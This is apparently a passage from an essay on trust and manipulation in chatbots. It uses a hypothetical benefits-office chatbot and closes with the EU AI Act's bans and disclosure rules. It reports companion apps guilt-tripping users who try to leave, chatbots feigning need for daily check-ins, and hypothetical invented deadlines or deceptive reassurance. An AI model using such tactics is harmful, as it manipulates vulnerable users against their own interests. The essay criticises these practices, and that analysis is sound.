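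But the office can respond to distrust with evidence. Manzini and colleagues want evidence from the assistant's design, its developer's practices and outside oversight. People need to rely less on trust when they have more evidence. Some claimants will never read an audit, and a warmer voice might win their trust where a published error rate wouldn't. A housing charity they already know would be a better intermediary, because it can also tell them when *not* to use the chatbot.

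### Can anyone trust a program?

Other philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for this discussion. *Keep Trusting* quotes Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, as calling the idea behind trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". He thinks only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis also consider talk of trust in voice assistants misplaced.

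Manzini and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this position. Relying on something means predicting what it will do from what it has done before. Trusting someone also means expecting her to show good will or honour a commitment. A program has no good will and makes no commitments, so people can rely on it and be disappointed when it fails, as with a thermostat, but they can't trust it or be betrayed by it.

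Manzini and colleagues reply that trust in a program can be indirect trust in the people who built or tested it. They add that many users feel they trust a program even when they know it has no motives, and that this can leave them open to misuse. They also argue that reliance in the philosophers' sense requires regular, predictable behaviour, which complex AI systems often lack.

*Caveat usor* (2023) accepts that some forms of trust require a trustee with feelings or moral standing, but argues that trust can also be an unquestioning attitude. Someone who trusts in this sense has stopped asking whether the person or thing is doing its job. People can take this attitude towards a chatbot, and a designer should be wary of encouraging it, because a claimant who has stopped questioning the chatbot won't catch a wrong answer.

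Trust, defined here as willingness to depend on a chatbot when it could let you down, doesn't require the chatbot to have motives. But the sceptics are right that, in practice, a chatbot shouldn't say that it cares about a claimant or promises to protect her file. The office can make that promise, and she can hold the office to it.

### Salespeople and tutors

Gulati and Oliver propose thinking of chatbots as "highly skilled salespeople" working for the organisation that deploys them. They argue that people trust a chatbot because it writes fluently, seems socially present, answers promptly and consistently, and saves effort. None of these qualities shows that the chatbot is working for the user. They see plans to put advertising in ChatGPT's answers as a sign that the conflict of interest between organisation and user is growing.

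The comparison is useful because people already know how to deal with salespeople. They can enjoy the conversation and take the advice while remembering who pays the adviser. However, Gulati and Oliver claim that the deploying organisation's objectives are rarely aligned with users' well-being, and they don't measure this in their short paper. A benefits office, for example, may well want what the claimant wants, in which case its chatbot would be more like a good clerk than a salesperson.

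Supporters of relational design, which deliberately builds a friendly relationship with the user, point out that people give up on treatment, studying or claims for many reasons besides lack of information. They may be bored, ashamed or lonely, and someone who likes a chatbot may persist for longer. Manzini and colleagues describe an AI tutor that is friendly so that young people will work with it on their calculus. They find this acceptable if it doesn't give pupils false beliefs about the tutor's competence or alignment.

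The same argument could apply to a patient who wants help remembering his tablets. A chatbot might recall how queasy they made him last week and kindly ask about it, though this tells him nothing about whether the drug works. The friendliness still passes the tests of explanation and interest, because he can know exactly why the chatbot behaves this way and still approve, and taking the tablets was his own goal. It doesn't need to inform him about the drug, as long as his doctor already has.

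Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, doubts that people can respond to a chatbot's friendliness without forming false beliefs about it. TechCentral.ie's *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* reports her view that chatbots offer "pretend empathy", and that people who feel a connection with one start to think it is alive and loves them. If she is right, a friendly tutor will often produce the beliefs that Manzini and colleagues want to rule out. The article cites interviews with parents whose children are convinced there is a person inside the device. These interviews show that some users form such beliefs, but not how often adults using a medication reminder do.

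The benefits of relational design are also hard to establish from what users say. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), regular users of companion chatbots said the relationships were good for their social health, while non-users thought they would be harmful. But people who had bad experiences have probably stopped using them regularly, and non-users are guessing. A supplier that says its friendly chatbot helps people complete treatment or claims should have to show this in a randomised comparison with a merely polite one. The comparison should also measure accuracy, since training a model to be warm can make it less accurate.

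### Saying too much

A chatbot can harm someone without telling her anything false. Manzini and colleagues warn that people who trust an assistant too much may reveal highly sensitive information, which criminals could obtain and use for fraud. Gulati and Oliver suggest that typing makes people more willing to reveal such information, because they see no face and no sign of judgment. The two also speculate that companies avoid giving chatbots faces for this reason, but they offer no evidence for this.

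The benefits chatbot creates a more ordinary danger. Suppose it asks the claimant how she is coping, and she replies that her boyfriend stays most nights and helps with the food. Under some benefit rules, this could affect her benefits. She thought she was answering a friendly question, but the office now has a record of what she said about her household. If the office wants to know who lives with her, it should ask directly and explain why.

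Talking freely can also help a claimant. If she mentions an illness, the chatbot may discover that she qualifies for a benefit she hadn't heard of, so the office shouldn't try to stop people volunteering information. Before the conversation starts, the chatbot should say who can read the transcript, how long the office keeps it, and whether remarks made in passing can affect a claim. It should ask only for what the rules require. If a claimant starts to describe something irrelevant and private, the chatbot can tell her she doesn't need to.

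### Keeping lonely people talking

The clearest examples of manipulation come from companion apps, whose makers often earn more when people stay longer. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an audit of five major companion platforms. When users signalled they were about to leave, all five used what researcher Julian De Freitas calls "emotional manipulation tactics". These included making people feel guilty and suggesting they weren't free to go. Such messages serve the company, give users no useful information, and would sound absurd if the company explained them.

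Other designs work more slowly. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes chatbots that unlock new abilities for people who visit often, and others that act as if they need the user to check on them every day. Boine, a researcher who tried the companion app Replika, says in a Scientific American report that companies use techniques known to increase addiction to technology.

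It is less clear how many people become dependent. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study in which the researchers' questionnaire classed 76% of 1,000 users as lightly to moderately dependent. That share is so high that the questionnaire may be counting a good deal of ordinary use as dependence.

Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, separates dependence from reliance and emotional attachment, which questionnaires on chatbot dependence tend to mix. Yan calls people dependent only if they have lost control of their use or their lives suffer because of it. By this definition, someone can talk to a chatbot every day and be fond of it without being dependent.

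Yan reviewed 51 peer-reviewed publications, of which 22 reported direct evidence about users' experiences or related traits. None provided strong evidence of cause and effect. Many surveyed people only once and found that those with higher dependence scores were also lonelier, more anxious or more depressed. Such surveys can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots.

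Another review reached a similar conclusion about attachment and addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on an analysis of 12 studies by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. They applied the strict definition from attachment theory, in which a person does four things:

- tries to stay close to the other party
- turns to them for comfort when distressed
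- uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world
- feels distress when separated from them

The criterion for addiction was loss of control, neglect of other parts of life, or continued use despite real harm. The 12 studies showed that people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but they didn't establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. One of the studies surveyed students who used Replika. About 90% reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. This suggests many found it comforting, but people can find comfort in something without being attached to it in the strict sense.

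The review shows that the evidence is weak, not that nobody becomes addicted. Twelve studies is a small number, and some of them concerned physical robots. The original search records hadn't survived, so the reviewers had to check and partly rebuild their selection. (Yan's search records were incomplete too.)

UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research by Karen Shen and others suggesting that some people develop addictive patterns of use and that chatbot design could be partly to blame. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, which appears to cover the same study, reports that users said chatbots dominated their thoughts, that they had tried and failed to quit, and that they felt distressed when they couldn't get access. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some people grieve when a companion's personality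 changes, which resembles distress at separation. These accounts show that some users suffer, but not how common such problems are or whether a clinician would diagnose an addiction.

The same product can both help and harm users. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports both effects. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a randomised study lasting several weeks in which some patterns of use were linked to short-term relief or companionship, but heavy or emotionally expressive use was sometimes linked to greater loneliness and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The heavy users may have been lonelier or more troubled to begin with.

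A designer doesn't have to wait for researchers to settle whether this is addiction. Trying to make a user feel guilty for leaving is manipulative even if she closes the app without hesitation.

The benefits office's chatbot could become a confidant even though the office doesn't earn money from claimants' attention. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* notes that students sometimes use a chatbot as a companion even when it was introduced as a support tool. The office should therefore test that when a claimant says goodbye, the chatbot reminds her of anything she still has to do and then stops. The office also shouldn't count long conversations or frequent visits as success, because a claimant may return only because the first answer was unclear. If she returns every evening to talk about her worries, the chatbot should offer to put her in touch with a person.

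### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on manipulation and disclosure. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to make a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that distort people's behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A claimant who is about to lose her home could well be in such a situation.

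The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the national authorities that enforce them only received their powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Amendments adopted in 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, kept the existing bans and added new ones on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* says the new bans will apply from 2 December 2026.

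Article 5(1)(a) is much narrower than the three questions above because it requires significant harm. An invented deadline for payslips is deceptive, but if the claimant uploads them and gets her money sooner, a regulator would struggle to show significant harm. If a chatbot used deceptive reassurance to talk her out of challenging a wrong refusal, she could lose months of support, and the chatbot would be much closer to breaching the ban. An office that asked only whether a design was legal could therefore approve a lot of manipulation.

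Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with AI. Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* describes an exception where this would already be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. According to Data Protection Report, an organisation that develops a chatbot under its own brand counts as a provider, so the benefits office would probably have this disclosure duty even if it rented the underlying model.

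The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office would be unwise to rely on the exception, since one sentence at the start of the conversation removes any doubt. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission says the disclosure rules are meant to reduce deception and manipulation. They can't prevent all of it, because a chatbot can still give users a made-up deadline after telling them it is a machine.

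A national authority would normally enforce these rules for a chatbot built on another company's model. The Commission's AI Office handles chatbots whose provider also provides the model, as well as chatbots built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

The benefits chatbot may face further duties, because the Act treats some AI systems that affect access to essential services as high-risk. The AI Omnibus postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. The rules include requirements for technical documentation and human oversight, and an office that already sends doubtful cases to a caseworker has begun to provide the oversight.
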